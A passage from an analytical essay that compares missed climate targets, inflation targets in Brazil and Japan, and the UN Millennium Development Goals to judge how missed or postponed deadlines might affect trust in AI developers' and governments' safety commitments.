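Jiang and colleagues did not trace what every company that missed a target promised next, but they give examples of what happened to targets that disappeared. Hyundai Motor moved its target years to 2030 and 2050, citing the goals of the Paris Agreement. Finnair had promised a 17 per cent improvement in emissions intensity between 2013 and 2020. By 2019 it had achieved 54 per cent of that improvement and called the target unreachable. It then promised to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero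 by 2045, as Columbia News Service reports. These later commitments were more ambitious and precise than the one Finnair had abandoned, though not necessarily more believable.

The number of climate promises has also grown. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) counted at least 1,935 countries, regions, cities and companies with net zero or similar targets in September 2025, up from 769 in December 2020, and Net Zero Tracker describes rollbacks as the exception. The largest companies' targets have become slightly more ambitious. NewClimate Institute's *Slow improvement in companies’ climate targets threatened by potential new offsetting loophole* (2024) found that 51 of them had committed to cutting emissions by an average of 30 per cent by 2030, well short of the 43 per cent needed to limit warming to 1.5°C. These totals do not separate companies that missed a 2020 target from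 those that met one or never had one, so they show only that widespread misses did not stop new promises.

The quality of those promises may have suffered. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental records, and suggested that some had noticed the lack of penalties and made promises they did not intend to keep. A simpler explanation is that the greenest companies set targets first. Some of the later companies set their targets between 2017 and 2020, before they could have seen how the 2020 targets turned out.

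AI companies may find it harder than companies with climate targets to drop a target unnoticed. Only sixteen signed the Seoul commitments, so a journalist could check all of them in an afternoon, and a missing safety framework is easier to notice than missing emissions data. Promises about internal security or testing are much harder to check, so for those the record on climate targets is probably the better guide.

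Disclosure rules alone might not solve the problem. Climate targets disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, perhaps because companies under scrutiny preferred dropping a target to missing it openly. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that companies in countries without such rules may have reported lower-quality successes. Companies whose emissions got more media coverage met more of their targets and let fewer disappear, although that could also be because companies with good records attract more coverage.

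### Responses to a miss and what they signal

A party that misses a deadline can keep the same goal and work harder to reach it late. *Dynamics of multiple-goal pursuit* (2007) traces the choice between increasing effort and abandoning a goal to how people feel about their progress, how near the goal is and how likely they think they are to reach it. Extra effort is good evidence of seriousness if outsiders can see what the party spends or gives up, for example by hiring staff or delaying a product. A statement that the party is redoubling its efforts is weak evidence because making it requires no sacrifice.

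A party that misses a deadline may lower its aim. Sharif and Shu cite research in which people set lower goals after learning they had performed badly. A smaller promise is more convincing if it comes with a reason outsiders can check, such as a published account of which part of the work proved impossible.

Postponing a deadline is more convincing if the new date falls while the same people are still in charge. Most of the executives who set Finnair's 2045 target will have left long before it comes due, whereas outsiders could check its 2025 target much sooner.

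A party that drops dates altogether and asks for the same outcome "urgently" can no longer miss a deadline, but it also loses whatever pressure the deadline created. Outsiders may reasonably conclude that it expects to be late. If an AI developer instead decided that a calendar date was unsuitable, it could show this by replacing the date with a precise capability trigger.

A party can also stop reporting on its target. Of the companies that reported on their 2020 climate targets, about 88 per cent had met them. Of the targets that companies stopped reporting on and that Jiang and colleagues could check, about 37 per cent had been met. Outsiders who noticed a company's silence therefore had good reason to think it had probably missed its target, but Jiang and colleagues found no media coverage of any of the disappearances. While nobody is checking, silence does the least damage to the company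 of any of these responses.

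## Inflation targets: when misses loosen expectations and when they do not

A central bank cannot quietly drop an inflation target the way many companies dropped their climate targets. Statistics offices publish the inflation rate, usually monthly, and investors and professional forecasters immediately compare it with the target.

A central bank with an inflation target promises to keep the yearly rise in prices near a stated figure, about 2 per cent in most rich countries. When inflation is too high, the bank uses its main tool and raises the short-term interest rate, which makes borrowing more expensive, reduces spending and puts some people out of work. Firms and workers act on the inflation they expect, so if they believe in the target, the bank can bring inflation down with less unemployment.

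Most inflation targets have no end date, so missing one usually means spending months or years away from the stated figure. Two exceptions were the Bank of Japan's 2013 promise to reach 2 per cent within two years and Brazil's targets, which a government council set for each calendar year, with a band around each figure (Bonomo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024, *Abrupt Monetary Policy Change and Unanchoring of Inflation Expectations*). If inflation ended the year outside the band, the head of the central bank had to explain why in an open letter to the finance minister.

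### A test of whether expectations are anchored

Bundick, Smith and Van der Meer (2024), in *Maintaining the Anchor*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City that they updated in June 2026, describe long-run expectations with one equation:

expectation now = ρ × expectation last month + (1 − ρ) × target + δ × inflation surprise

The inflation surprise is the difference between actual inflation and what people forecast a month earlier. If δ is zero, long-run expectations stay at the target whatever inflation does, so they are anchored. If δ is above zero, every surprise shifts them, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the shift fades.

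Even a small δ can matter. To illustrate unanchored expectations, Bundick and colleagues set δ at 0.05, in line with their estimates for Norway and Japan before the pandemic, and ρ at 0.995. If inflation came in half a percentage point above forecast, the long-run expectation would rise by only 0.025 points, but half of that rise would remain more than eleven years later. Ten such surprises in a row would add about a quarter of a point.

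Nobody can observe long-run inflation expectations from day to day, so Bundick and colleagues inferred them from bond markets. Each time a statistics office published inflation figures, they calculated the surprise as the published figure minus the median forecast in a Bloomberg survey. They then measured how far a distant interest rate moved that day, usually the rate that bond prices implied for a one-year loan starting nine years later. The effects of a price shock should have faded by then, so if the distant rate jumps on bad inflation news, investors probably doubt that the central bank will bring inflation back to target. For the United States, they had a more direct measure, the gap between the yields on ordinary bonds and on bonds that compensate holders for inflation.

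The test can work even with little data. In a simulated economy where expectations were anchored for 111 months and then unanchored for 45, it detected the change.

### The surge after 2020

Bundick and colleagues applied the test to the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Sweden, Switzerland, Norway, Australia and New Zealand. Inflation rose above target in all nine after the pandemic, with peaks ranging from 3.4 per cent in Switzerland to 10.2 per cent in Sweden. But the test could not distinguish δ from zero in any of them during the surge.

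A short sample can hide a real effect, because its estimates are often too imprecise to distinguish from zero. But if expectations had loosened, the estimates should still have risen, and in five of the nine countries they fell. The only sizeable rise was in Switzerland, which had the shortest sample, and it was statistically significant only when Bundick and colleagues allowed for changes in energy prices. In the United Kingdom, Japan and Norway, expectations had been poorly anchored before the surge and seemed to become better anchored during it, although the change could be due to chance.

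Bundick and colleagues suggest that the central banks' forceful response explains this. To see how investors expected officials to react, they ran the same kind of test on interest rates over the next one or two years. After August 2020, inflation news moved these rates less in all nine countries because officials were treating the first price rises as temporary. Once inflation passed the target, the news moved rates much more everywhere except Japan, apparently because investors had concluded that the banks would fight inflation.

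The timing supports this explanation, but eight of the nine banks behaved alike, so there was little to compare them with. The exception, Japan, barely raised its rates, and expectations there became no less anchored. But Japanese inflation had been too low for years, so the surge initially brought it closer to the bank's target, and investors had less reason to interpret inaction as giving up on that target.

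Anchored expectations also seem to have reduced the unemployment needed to bring inflation back down. Economists measure this with the sacrifice ratio, which is the extra unemployment, added up over quarters, for each percentage point by which inflation falls. In the United States the ratio was 0.37 after the pandemic, compared with 2.9 in the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker ended a long period of high inflation. Bundick and colleagues simulated the recent episode with slightly unanchored expectations (δ = 0.01). To achieve the same fall in inflation, the Federal Reserve would have had to tighten until the interest rate on two-year government debt reached 13 per cent, and the ratio would have been about 2.

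### Brazil in August 2011

Brazil allows a comparison that the nine rich economies did not. Dilma Rousseff became president in January 2011 and appointed a new head of the central bank. She could dismiss the bank's board members at will. Inflation was about 6 per cent, above the target of 4.5 per cent. The bank raised its interest rate at five meetings in a row, to 12.5 per cent.

On 31 August the bank cut its rate by half a point. Two of the seven board members voted against the cut, and none of the forecasters in the bank's survey had predicted it. Officials cited a worsening world economy, but the minutes of that meeting recorded widespread above-target inflation and record-low unemployment. Several former heads and board members told newspapers that the bank had changed its goals or yielded to political pressure. The rate eventually fell to 7.25 per cent.

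Forecasters could update their survey entries every day, so Bonomo and colleagues could see their reactions to the rate cut within a day or two. The forecasters lowered their interest rate forecasts and raised their inflation forecasts, even for four years ahead. If they had accepted the official explanation, they would have lowered both. Forecasters who were more surprised by the cut also raised their long-run inflation forecasts more, by about 0.7 points for each extra point of surprise.

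Bonomo and colleagues date the return of anchored expectations to August 2016, five years after the cut. They compare those five years with the period before, starting in July 2008, and the period after, ending in December 2019.

| | Anchored periods | August 2011 to August 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast for one to two years ahead, minus the target | 0.04 points | 1.03 points |
| Average forecast for three to four years ahead, minus the target | −0.04 points | 0.53 points |
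| Spread of forecasts for three to four years ahead | 0.28 points | 0.50 points |
| Change in the three-to-four-year forecast when the next year's forecast rises by one point | 0.02 points | 0.18 points |

The recovery came after Congress removed Rousseff from office and the new president, Michel Temer, appointed a new finance minister and a new head of the central bank. Two former heads of the bank publicly called for higher inflation targets for 2016 and 2017 to ease a deep recession, but the new head kept the existing ones. In June 2017 the government unexpectedly announced a lower target of 4 per cent for 2020, and the median forecast for that year immediately moved to 4 per cent.

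Cortes and Paiva (2017) had already found strong evidence, in *Deconstructing credibility*, that the bank moved to looser, more discretionary policy after 2011. They described their evidence that this had affected expectations as preliminary.

### Does giving up do more harm than missing?

These episodes suggest that forecasters and investors lose much more faith in a central bank when it visibly stops trying to hit its target than when it tries and misses. Brazilian inflation had been above target for months before August 2011, but long-run forecasts did not jump until the central bank made a surprise interest rate cut that month, which looked like a retreat from the target. The bank surprised forecasters with another cut in January 2017, but they lowered their inflation forecasts because they thought it was responding to falling inflation.

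Even a committed bank would have missed its target when prices surged around the world, so by the Bayesian reasoning about seriousness, the miss revealed little about its commitment. Starting to cut rates when inflation was well above target and unemployment was at a record low revealed more, because a committed bank would be much less likely to do that.

The Brazilian evidence is strongest for the first few days, when little else had changed. Bonomo and colleagues also checked that global events and worries about public finances could not explain the sudden jump in forecasts. But they cannot attribute all five years of high expectations to one decision. Inflation stayed above target and reached double digits in late 2015, while the government's finances worsened, so continued misses probably helped keep expectations high.

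In Bonomo and colleagues' model, misses also loosen expectations somewhat. Forecasters estimate the bank's true target from what officials announce, the interest rates they set and the inflation that follows. Forecasters give less weight to announcements from a less credible bank, so a surprise rate cut or unexpectedly high inflation makes them suspect a higher target. However, the model assumes a level of credibility for each period, so it cannot explain how one rate cut could destroy that credibility.

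Officials can also weaken a target by redefining it. In December 2003 the British government replaced a target of 2.5 per cent on one price index with 2 per cent on another that had been running about three-quarters of a point lower. The new target looked stricter but was in effect a quarter of a point looser. Bundick and colleagues found that British expectations were well anchored from 1998 to 2003 and less so from 2004 to 2021. They suggest that the switch may have made people doubt the target's stability, but the later period also included the financial crisis and Brexit, which raised inflation.

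An openly announced change seems to have done less harm. In August 2020 the Federal Reserve said it would aim for inflation of 2 per cent on average, which allowed some overshooting after years below target. Some economists blamed this strategy for a weak response to the surge in inflation. But investors also expected a weaker response from the other eight banks, which had not changed their strategies.

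For AI, the closest parallel to the Brazilian cut would be a developer releasing a model before finishing the safeguards it had promised, and giving a reason that few outsiders believed. If the parallel holds, this release would damage trust in the developer's next promise more than publishing a safety document two months late would. Bonomo and colleagues' results depend on how forecasters interpreted the cut, whatever the officials' motives, so a company with a good private reason for relaxing a commitment could lose trust in the same way.

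### How long a reputation lasts

In March 2021 Brazil's central bank began raising interest rates, more than a year before the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank. Some of its officials warned that inflation expectations might otherwise become unanchored. Bocola and colleagues tried to explain why Brazil had to move first by estimating how far long-run inflation expectations moved when a central bank raised its interest rate by one percentage point more than investors had expected. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for 2010 to 2024.

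| | Measured from financial markets | Measured from surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −0.48 | −0.18 |
| Chile | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Mexico | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Euro area | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| United Kingdom | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| United States | −0.09 | −0.04 |

Only the Brazilian figures are statistically distinguishable from zero. Bocola and colleagues infer that investors were less certain of the Brazilian bank's commitment and so treated each rate decision as news about it. The estimates average over a period that includes the 2011 cut and its aftermath, so they may not describe the bank today.

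A central bank with a weak reputation has to raise interest rates more to bring inflation down. In Bocola and colleagues' model of Brazil, the bank raises rates so aggressively to build its reputation that it acts as though each point of lost output reduced inflation four times as much as it really does. When investors are most uncertain about the bank, the figure is nine times. As its reputation improves, the bank can control inflation with smaller rate changes, which they call a "reputation dividend". Similarly, an AI company with a good record might only need to explain a late safety plan, while one with a bad record might have to delay a product before anyone believed its explanation.

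Old failures to control inflation may affect a central bank's behaviour for decades. *Inflation Targeting and the Legacy of High Inflation* (Jácome, Magud and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, compared how strongly central banks with inflation targets respond when forecasts depart from those targets. Banks changed their interest rates by an average of 20 to 30 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for each percentage point of departure. Banks in countries with a history of high inflation added about 26 basis points more. The paper counted a country as having such a history if its average inflation, measured up to ten years before it adopted a target, was in the top quarter of the sample.

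Central banks did not respond significantly less as they gained experience with a target, which Jácome and colleagues call a credibility puzzle. One reason, in their model, is that people who lived through high inflation still expect some of it, so the bank must hold output below its normal level until the memory fades.

This seems to conflict with Amador and Phelan's argument that old defaults reveal less than recent ones. But Jácome and colleagues measured what central banks do, and officials may be more cautious than the public's beliefs require. In Brazil, professional forecasters' inflation expectations returned to the target within months of a change of leadership.

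A new target may not change beliefs by itself. In a Bank of England working paper, *Targeting inflation expectations?*, Duggal (2026) compared forecasts from before and after 32 countries adopted inflation targets. Inflation fell after adoption, but forecasters' expectations for the following year hardly moved. Duggal concludes that central banks earn credibility by delivering lower inflation.

Adopting a target can still steady expectations. Bundick and Smith found in earlier work that long-term US inflation expectations stopped reacting to inflation news after the Federal Reserve adopted its 2 per cent target in 2012. A party that sets itself an AI safety deadline should probably expect little trust until it has met one.

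### When people go on believing a bank that misses

Continued trust after a miss can harm those who rely on the promise. From 2009 to early 2020, inflation in the euro area averaged 1.25 per cent, while the European Central Bank was aiming for just under 2. Professional forecasters still expected about 1.9 per cent in the long run. By the usual test, the bank had kept its credibility through a decade of misses, nearly all in the same direction.

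Unexpectedly low inflation cost governments money because they had borrowed for years ahead at interest rates that allowed for inflation of about 1.9 per cent. Their debts ended up worth more in real terms than they had planned. Andreolli and Rey (2024), in *Fiscal Consequences of Missing an Inflation Target*, estimated this cost by multiplying the error in expected inflation by the average number of years until the debt falls due and by the ratio of debt to GDP.

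In early 2022 Italy's debt securities were worth 127 per cent of GDP and had an average duration of 7.3 years, so its measure, the product of the two, was about 9.3. If inflation stayed half a percentage point below what lenders had expected, it would cost Italy about 4.7 per cent of GDP.

Andreolli and Rey estimate that missed inflation targets cost governments in ten euro-area countries and the United States an average of 1.66 per cent of GDP a year from 2000 to early 2021. Italy and Belgium, which had large debts and long repayment periods, lost 2.26 per cent, and Germany lost 1.06 per cent. These figures are probably too high, because the calculation treats each shortfall in inflation as permanent. When Andreolli and Rey extended the period to early 2022 to include the first part of the inflation surge, the average fell to 0.87 per cent. Bondholders gained what governments lost, so the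 misses mainly moved money from taxpayers to lenders.

A missed AI deadline could also do harm because people still believe the promise. If a legislature postponed a law because it trusted companies to finish safety plans by a certain date, it would lose more time with each delay it excused. Loss of trust therefore doesn't measure all the damage, and losing trust quickly would sometimes be useful.

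### Whose expectations matter

All the evidence on expectations in this section comes from professional forecasters and bond investors, and most people follow central banks far less closely. In *Central bank credibility*, an article published by the central banking think tank OMFIF, the economist Biagio Bossone argues that households base their inflation expectations on petrol, grocery and energy bills. Small firms mostly look at their own recent costs. Many people cannot identify their central bank's target, and the public did not notice when the Federal Reserve changed its strategy in 2020.

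If so, credibility cannot work mainly by persuading workers and shopkeepers to limit wage demands and price rises. Bossone thinks it works through financial markets instead. Investors accept lower interest rates from a country whose central bank they trust, and its currency holds its value, which keeps imports cheap. A trusted bank can also stop an extreme price spiral with less economic damage. Inflation in Türkiye passed 80 per cent after political interference in its monetary policy.

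Bossone also doubts that credibility explains why inflation fell faster in some rich economies than in others after the pandemic. He cites Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, who attributed most of the difference to supply shocks and their reversal. This is a reason for caution about the unemployment costs that Bundick and colleagues simulate, because firms in their model act directly on long-run expectations.

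The objection matters less for the comparison with AI. Few members of the public follow treaty talks or read safety frameworks, and the people whose trust matters are mostly diplomats, regulators, rival companies and campaigners, who, like bond investors, have reasons to pay attention. Findings about specialists may therefore apply to AI commitments, but they are little help in predicting whether a missed date would reduce public support for regulating AI.

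### What AI governance lacks

Central banks can change interest rates at the next meeting after a miss, so forecasters can judge their effort before the results arrive. A diplomat who misses a treaty date has no comparable action to take. An AI company can at least delay a product, so the evidence that effort protects credibility probably applies better to companies than to treaty talks.

Regular data also let researchers test central banks' credibility. Bundick and colleagues' simulation used 45 monthly observations after the change. If governments held one AI summit a year, collecting as many observations would take 45 years, by which time the technology would be very different.

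Bond prices help reveal what investors really expect from a central bank, because investors who misjudge it lose money. AI governance has no comparable market price for a government's promise to negotiate or a company's promise to test its models. Diplomats can praise a treaty date in public while privately expecting nothing from it, and they face no penalty for being wrong.

A central bank is also a single body that people can hold responsible. Brazilian forecasters knew whose decision had alarmed them in 2011, and by late 2016 both the president and the head of the bank had left office. When dozens of states miss a treaty deadline together, a change of leadership in one of them is unlikely to restore confidence in the talks. A company is easier to hold responsible than a group of states, but a new chief executive would have the same commercial reasons to break its promises.

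## The Bank of Japan's two-year promise and its six postponements

In April 2013 the Bank of Japan promised to bring inflation to 2 per cent in about two years. It postponed the date six times, and in April 2018 it stopped publishing a date but kept the target. Because the promise included a figure and a date, and forecasters reported their expectations every month, it is the closest parallel in monetary policy to a dated promise about AI.

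### The promise

Consumer prices in Japan had been flat or falling for nearly 15 years. Officials thought that firms and households had come to expect this and were holding back wages and spending, which kept prices down. In January 2013 the Bank of Japan raised its inflation goal from 1 to 2 per cent and said it would reach it as early as possible, without giving a date.

In April 2013, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, the Bank of Japan's board promised 2 per cent inflation "with a time horizon of about two years" (*Introduction of the "Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing"*, 2013). It also promised to double the monetary base (cash plus the money commercial banks hold at the central bank) within two years. A Bank of Japan speech in May described the pledge as "a strong and clear commitment".

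Takahide Kiuchi, one of the nine board members, proposed removing the two-year deadline for reaching the target and instead describing the two years as an intensive period for pursuing it. The other eight members voted against the proposal.

The bank kept the part of its promise that it controlled. The monetary base grew from 25 per cent of GDP at the end of 2012 to 57 per cent in early 2015, according to *Abenomics* (Hausman and Wieland, 2015), a study of Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's economic programme. But consumer prices rose only 0.2 per cent in the year to July 2015. Similarly, an AI company could be confident of meeting a deadline for hiring safety researchers, but much less confident of meeting one for their discoveries.

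### What forecasters believed at the start

The launch raised inflation expectations, though not to 2 per cent. *The Effects of QQE on Long-run Inflation Expectations in Japan* (Shintani and Soma, 2020) uses monthly forecasts from 28 professional forecasters to estimate their very long-run inflation expectations. The average rose from 0.14 per cent three months before the April announcement to 0.64 per cent three months after it. In the same period around the January announcement, which set a target but no date, the average rose only from 0.11 to 0.28 per cent.

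That comparison suggests that announcing a target achieved little by itself. It cannot separate the effect of the date from that of the huge asset purchases, because the board announced both at the same meeting. Expectations peaked at 1.18 per cent in the first half of 2014, before the bank had missed a deadline, so forecasters had never fully believed the promise.

Hattori and Yetman (2017), in *The evolution of inflation expectations in Japan*, measured how closely forecasts followed beliefs about long-run inflation. They treated each forecast as a weighted average of the latest inflation rate and the forecaster's own long-run figure, or anchor. For forecasts about two years ahead, the anchor's weight was 0.7 to 0.8 in Japan, about 0.9 in the United States and nearly 1 in Canada. A one-point fall in inflation would therefore lower a typical Japanese forecast by 0.2 to 0.3 points and hardly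 change a Canadian one.

Japanese forecasters also disagreed more about the anchor after 2013. The average rose, but the lowest estimates barely changed, which Hattori and Yetman interpret as a sign that some forecasters remained unconvinced. The increases in the average and in disagreement were both smaller after they adjusted for consumption tax increases. Their main estimates use ten years of data at a time, mostly from before the promise, so they are better evidence of the conditions in which the bank made the promise than of its effect.

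### Six new dates

The first four postponements came within thirteen months. Japan's fiscal year runs from April to March, so fiscal 2016 ended in March 2017.

| Announcement | When the bank expected 2 per cent | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | In about two years | About 24 months |
| April 2015 | First half of fiscal 2016 | 11 to 17 months |
| October 2015 | Second half of fiscal 2016 | 11 to 17 months |
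| January 2016 | First half of fiscal 2017 | 14 to 20 months |
| April 2016 | During fiscal 2017 | 11 to 23 months |
| November 2016 | Towards March 2019 | Up to 29 months |
| Sixth postponement | Around fiscal 2019 | 11 to 23 months when the bank dropped the date in April 2018 |

Five years after the promise, the target was still one to two years away. The fifth postponement moved the date past the end of Kuroda's term, as Investors King reported in *BOJ Stands Pat Even as It Delays Timing of Inflation Goal*.

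An October 2014 statement arguably counts as a seventh postponement. The bank said it expected to reach the target "in or around fiscal 2015", which some journalists reported as a delay. Officials denied it, and the word "about" in the original promise made the denial hard to disprove.

The bank's wording changed along with the date. In 2013 the board said it "will achieve" the 2 per cent inflation target. By April 2015 it was projecting when inflation would reach 2 per cent and saying that the timing depended on oil prices. This made later postponements less embarrassing, because the bank was revising a forecast instead of breaking a promise. An AI company could make the same change by replacing "we will publish" with "we expect to publish".

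Long-run inflation expectations began to fall along with oil prices in mid-2014, almost a year before the first postponement. Shintani and Soma found especially large drops in January 2015, May 2015 and February 2016. The last two came just after the postponements of 30 April 2015 and 29 January 2016. This timing is only weak evidence that postponements did some damage, because the bank also introduced a negative interest rate on 29 January 2016, and Shintani and Soma report no comparable drop after the postponements of October 2015 or April 2016. They attribute the decline mainly to falling oil prices.

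### Why inflation fell short

In April 2013 the bank forecast inflation of 1.9 per cent for fiscal 2015, but the result was zero. In *Why Did the BOJ Not Achieve the 2 Percent Inflation Target*, Kawamoto and Nakahama (2017), two economists at the bank, attributed about 1.0 point of the shortfall to an unexpected fall in oil prices and 0.3 points to a weaker economy. Another 0.7 points came from shocks that oil prices, the economy and the exchange rate could not explain. The economists took this remainder to mean that inflation expectations had risen less than the bank had hoped.

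By this calculation, inflation would have been only about 1 per cent if oil prices had moved as expected, so the bank would still have missed its target. The estimate for expectations is the least certain of the three, because it includes anything the model left out.

In September 2016 the bank published its own assessment of the policy, which Shintani and Soma quote. Besides oil, it blamed a slowdown in emerging economies and weak demand after the April 2014 consumption tax rise. It concluded that people in Japan form expectations largely by looking at past inflation, so a fall in oil prices lowered expected inflation as well as actual inflation.

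Hausman and Wieland had put more of the blame on the bank's credibility. In 2015 the ten-year inflation forecast in a survey of professionals was about 1.45 per cent. Hausman and Wieland calculated that if forecasters fully believed in the 2 per cent target, a forecast this low would require past inflation to have a weight of 40 to 50 per cent in their expectations. They considered that weight extreme. If forecasters instead believed that inflation would settle at 1.5 per cent, no such weight was necessary. They concluded that imperfect credibility was probably a large part of the explanation, though they could not rule out backward-looking expectations.

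The two accounts overlap, because people who forecast from past inflation are also choosing not to rely on the central bank's promises. After 15 years without inflation, that was reasonable even if they thought the bank was sincere.

After four postponements, the economist Takeo Hoshi wrote in *What Abenomics Is Missing* (2016) that nobody could doubt the Bank of Japan's commitment under Kuroda, only whether its policies worked. He contrasted this with the bank's decision to raise its interest rate in 2000, a year after cutting it to zero, while prices were still falling. In the invented example earlier, six independent misses lowered the belief that a party was serious from 60 to 19 per cent. Japan's misses, by contrast, shared causes that everyone could see, and the bank had responded by buying more assets and cutting interest rates. It kept its reputation for trying but could not persuade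 people that it would succeed.

### Why the bank dropped the date

Alongside its 2016 assessment, the bank made a promise tied to a condition instead of a date, similar to a capability trigger in an AI safety commitment. It would keep expanding the monetary base until inflation exceeded 2 per cent and stayed stably above that level. Money and Banking's *Bank of Japan at the policy frontier* (2016) described this as an attempt to strengthen belief in the bank's commitment after decades of deflation had damaged its credibility.

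On 27 April 2018, the bank removed the date for reaching its inflation target. Inflation was 0.9 per cent, and 85 per cent of economists in a survey doubted that Kuroda would reach the target before his new term ended in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *BOJ's Kuroda Starts New Term With Fresh Commitment to Easing*. Kuroda said the date had only been a forecast and that he wanted to avoid misunderstanding in the markets. Kazuo Momma, a former executive director of the bank, thought officials were losing confidence that they could meet the date.

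Every postponement had also given investors a reason to expect more stimulus. Inoue, in *BOJ's No CPI Timeframe for Flexible Policy*, reported that the bank wanted to discourage this expectation and be free to adjust its policy. Very low interest rates were reducing banks' profits and encouraging them to lend to riskier firms, so officials might have needed to reduce the stimulus before inflation reached 2 per cent. Hideo Kumano, another former official, told Bloomberg that the board had decided its freedom mattered more than any effect the date had on expectations.

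The date was therefore still putting pressure on the bank after five years of failure, even if few people believed the bank would meet it, and that pressure was part of the reason the bank dropped it. AI companies and governments may likewise want to abandon a date because it gives critics a regular occasion to demand more, so a date that they find awkward may still be useful.

### Did the date help, and did delay wear it out?

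The case that the date helped rests on the jump in long-run inflation expectations in April 2013 and on the part of that rise that lasted. Shintani and Soma estimate that these expectations averaged −0.42 per cent between November 2008 and March 2013 and 0.87 per cent from then until March 2017, a period that includes five postponements. Short-run changes in expected inflation also affected long-run expectations less than before. If the date contributed to these gains, its benefit lasted through several missed deadlines. However, the asset purchases may explain most of the gains, and the earlier average includes the aftermath of the global financial crisis.

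Inflation expectations started to fall before the first postponement, which counts against the opposing reading that each delay taught people to ignore the next date. Forecasters could see from the monthly figures that inflation was too low, and they had usually worked out that the bank would miss its date before it announced a delay. By 2018 few economists believed the bank's timetable, and Kumano said that officials themselves had stopped arguing that it had much influence on expectations.

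On this evidence, low inflation probably did more damage than the postponements. AI promises could turn out differently because outsiders get no monthly figures on a company's unpublished safety plan or a government's private willingness to sign a treaty. A postponement may be the first they hear of a problem, so it could change their beliefs much more than it did in Japan.

### After inflation returned

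In December 2024, under Kuroda's successor, Kazuo Ueda, the bank published a review of 25 years of policy. The review estimated that large-scale stimulus had raised GDP by 1.3 to 1.8 per cent on average and inflation by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, according to *BOJ bids final farewell to Kuroda's radical policy experiment* (Kihara, 2024). The stimulus had shifted inflation expectations somewhat, but not enough to reach 2 per cent. The economist Hiroshi Yoshikawa objected that the theory behind the policy was wrong and that the bank was instead blaming the public's deflationary mindset.

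Tsuru, another commentator on the review, argued in *The 2% Price Stability Goal Was Too Challenging* that a 1 per cent target would have suited Japan better. Shintani and Soma had found that expectations settled near that level, so the bank might have been able to keep a less ambitious promise.

Inflation eventually rose for reasons that had little to do with the promise. In Ueda (2024), *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy*, the governor attributed changes in firms' behaviour to labour shortages and the surge in import prices after the pandemic began. In a survey by the bank, more than 80 per cent of firms said it had become easier to pass on higher costs, and about 90 per cent said they had become more willing to raise wages.

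By March 2025 inflation had exceeded 2 per cent for nearly three years, according to a Bank of Japan speech. Officials also reported that medium- and long-term inflation expectations were rising steadily. The Standard's *Japan households expect prices to keep rising survey shows* reported that, in a December 2025 survey, 83 per cent of households expected prices to be higher in five years. On average, households expected prices to rise by 11.6 per cent within one year, far above the 2 per cent target.

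On 30 October 2026 the bank judged for the first time that underlying inflation, which leaves out temporary influences, was "generally consistent" with its 2 per cent target. This was nearly 14 years after the bank set the target, according to Jiji Press's *BOJ Says Inflation Generally Consistent with 2 Pct Target* (2026). Ueda added that the bank had not yet met the target in a sustainable and stable way. Xinhua's *Japan's core consumer prices in October rise 2.2 pct year on year* (2026) put inflation excluding fresh food at 2.2 per cent in October.

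The missed dates did not stop inflation expectations from rising once people saw prices go up. They may have slowed the rise, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the 15 years of deflation before the promise. They also did not make the bank's later commitments less reliable. The bank kept its large-scale stimulus until March 2024, nearly two years after inflation had passed 2 per cent, which broadly fits its conditional promise of 2016. In January 2025 it forecast that inflation would be consistent with the target in the later part of a period ending in March 2027, and its October 2026 judgement fell within that period. These later commitments were less demanding than the first, because one had no date and the other was only a forecast.

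Japan's recovery also depended on an outside shock that raised prices whether or not people believed the bank's promise. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a serious accident that pushed governments to reach an agreement after they had missed the deadline.

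## Development goals: did the dates speed progress where targets were missed

The United Nations set a single date, 2015, for a list of targets covering more than a hundred developing countries, whereas the Bank of Japan set a date for one target in one country. The developing countries missed many of their targets, but comparing their progress before and after the UN set the targets gives some idea of whether the date helped anyway.

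In September 2000, UN member states adopted the Millennium Declaration, which promised large cuts in poverty, disease and early death. In 2001, UN officials turned its promises into the eight Millennium Development Goals (MDGs). Most of the targets measured progress from 1990 to 2015, so ten of the twenty-five years had passed before the goals existed.

The table gives the results for the main targets and the number of countries where progress became markedly faster after 2000. That number comes from *Change of Pace*, a Brookings Institution study by McArthur and Rasmussen (2017). They counted a country if its annual rate of progress rose by at least one percentage point for the two death rates, or at least a third of a point for the other indicators.

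| Target for 2015 | Result for developing countries | Low-income countries with markedly faster progress | Middle-income countries with markedly faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve extreme poverty | Met early | 4 of 11 | 11 of 25 |
| Halve the share of people without safe water | Met (about 30% to 11%) | 11 of 61 | 1 of 77 |
| Halve the share without sanitation | Missed (57% to 38%) | 11 of 62 | 1 of 77 |
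| Halve the share who are undernourished | Narrowly missed (24% to 13%) | 33 of 55 | 17 of 37 |
| Cut the death rate of under-fives by two thirds | Missed (100 to 47 per 1,000 births) | 42 of 65 | 23 of 89 |
| Cut the death rate of mothers by three quarters | Missed (fell by less than half) | 35 of 65 | 26 of 82 |
| All children complete primary school | Missed | 29 of 40 | 19 of 38 |

Whether a target was met is a poor guide to whether progress sped up. The world easily met the water target, although progress sped up in hardly any countries. Child deaths began to fall faster in two thirds of the poorest countries, but the world still missed the target for reducing them.

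### Reaching the target or quickening the pace

A target can therefore be judged by whether the country reached it by the date or by whether the country progressed faster than before. The second is the better test of whether the date did any good before it passed, although it assumes that the old pace would otherwise have continued.

Suppose that in 1990, 180 of every 1,000 children in a country die before their fifth birthday, and that this rate falls by 2 per cent a year to 147 in 2000. The country then doubles its pace to 4 per cent a year. By 2015 the rate is 80, which misses the target of 60. At the old pace it would have been 109, so 29 more children in every 1,000 survive. To reach the target, the country would have had to cut the rate by 5.8 per cent a year from 2000, nearly three times its earlier pace. These invented rates of decline are close to McArthur and Rasmussen's estimates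 for the average country in sub-Saharan Africa, where child deaths fell by 2.1 per cent a year from 1996 to 2001 and by 4.1 per cent a year from then to 2015.

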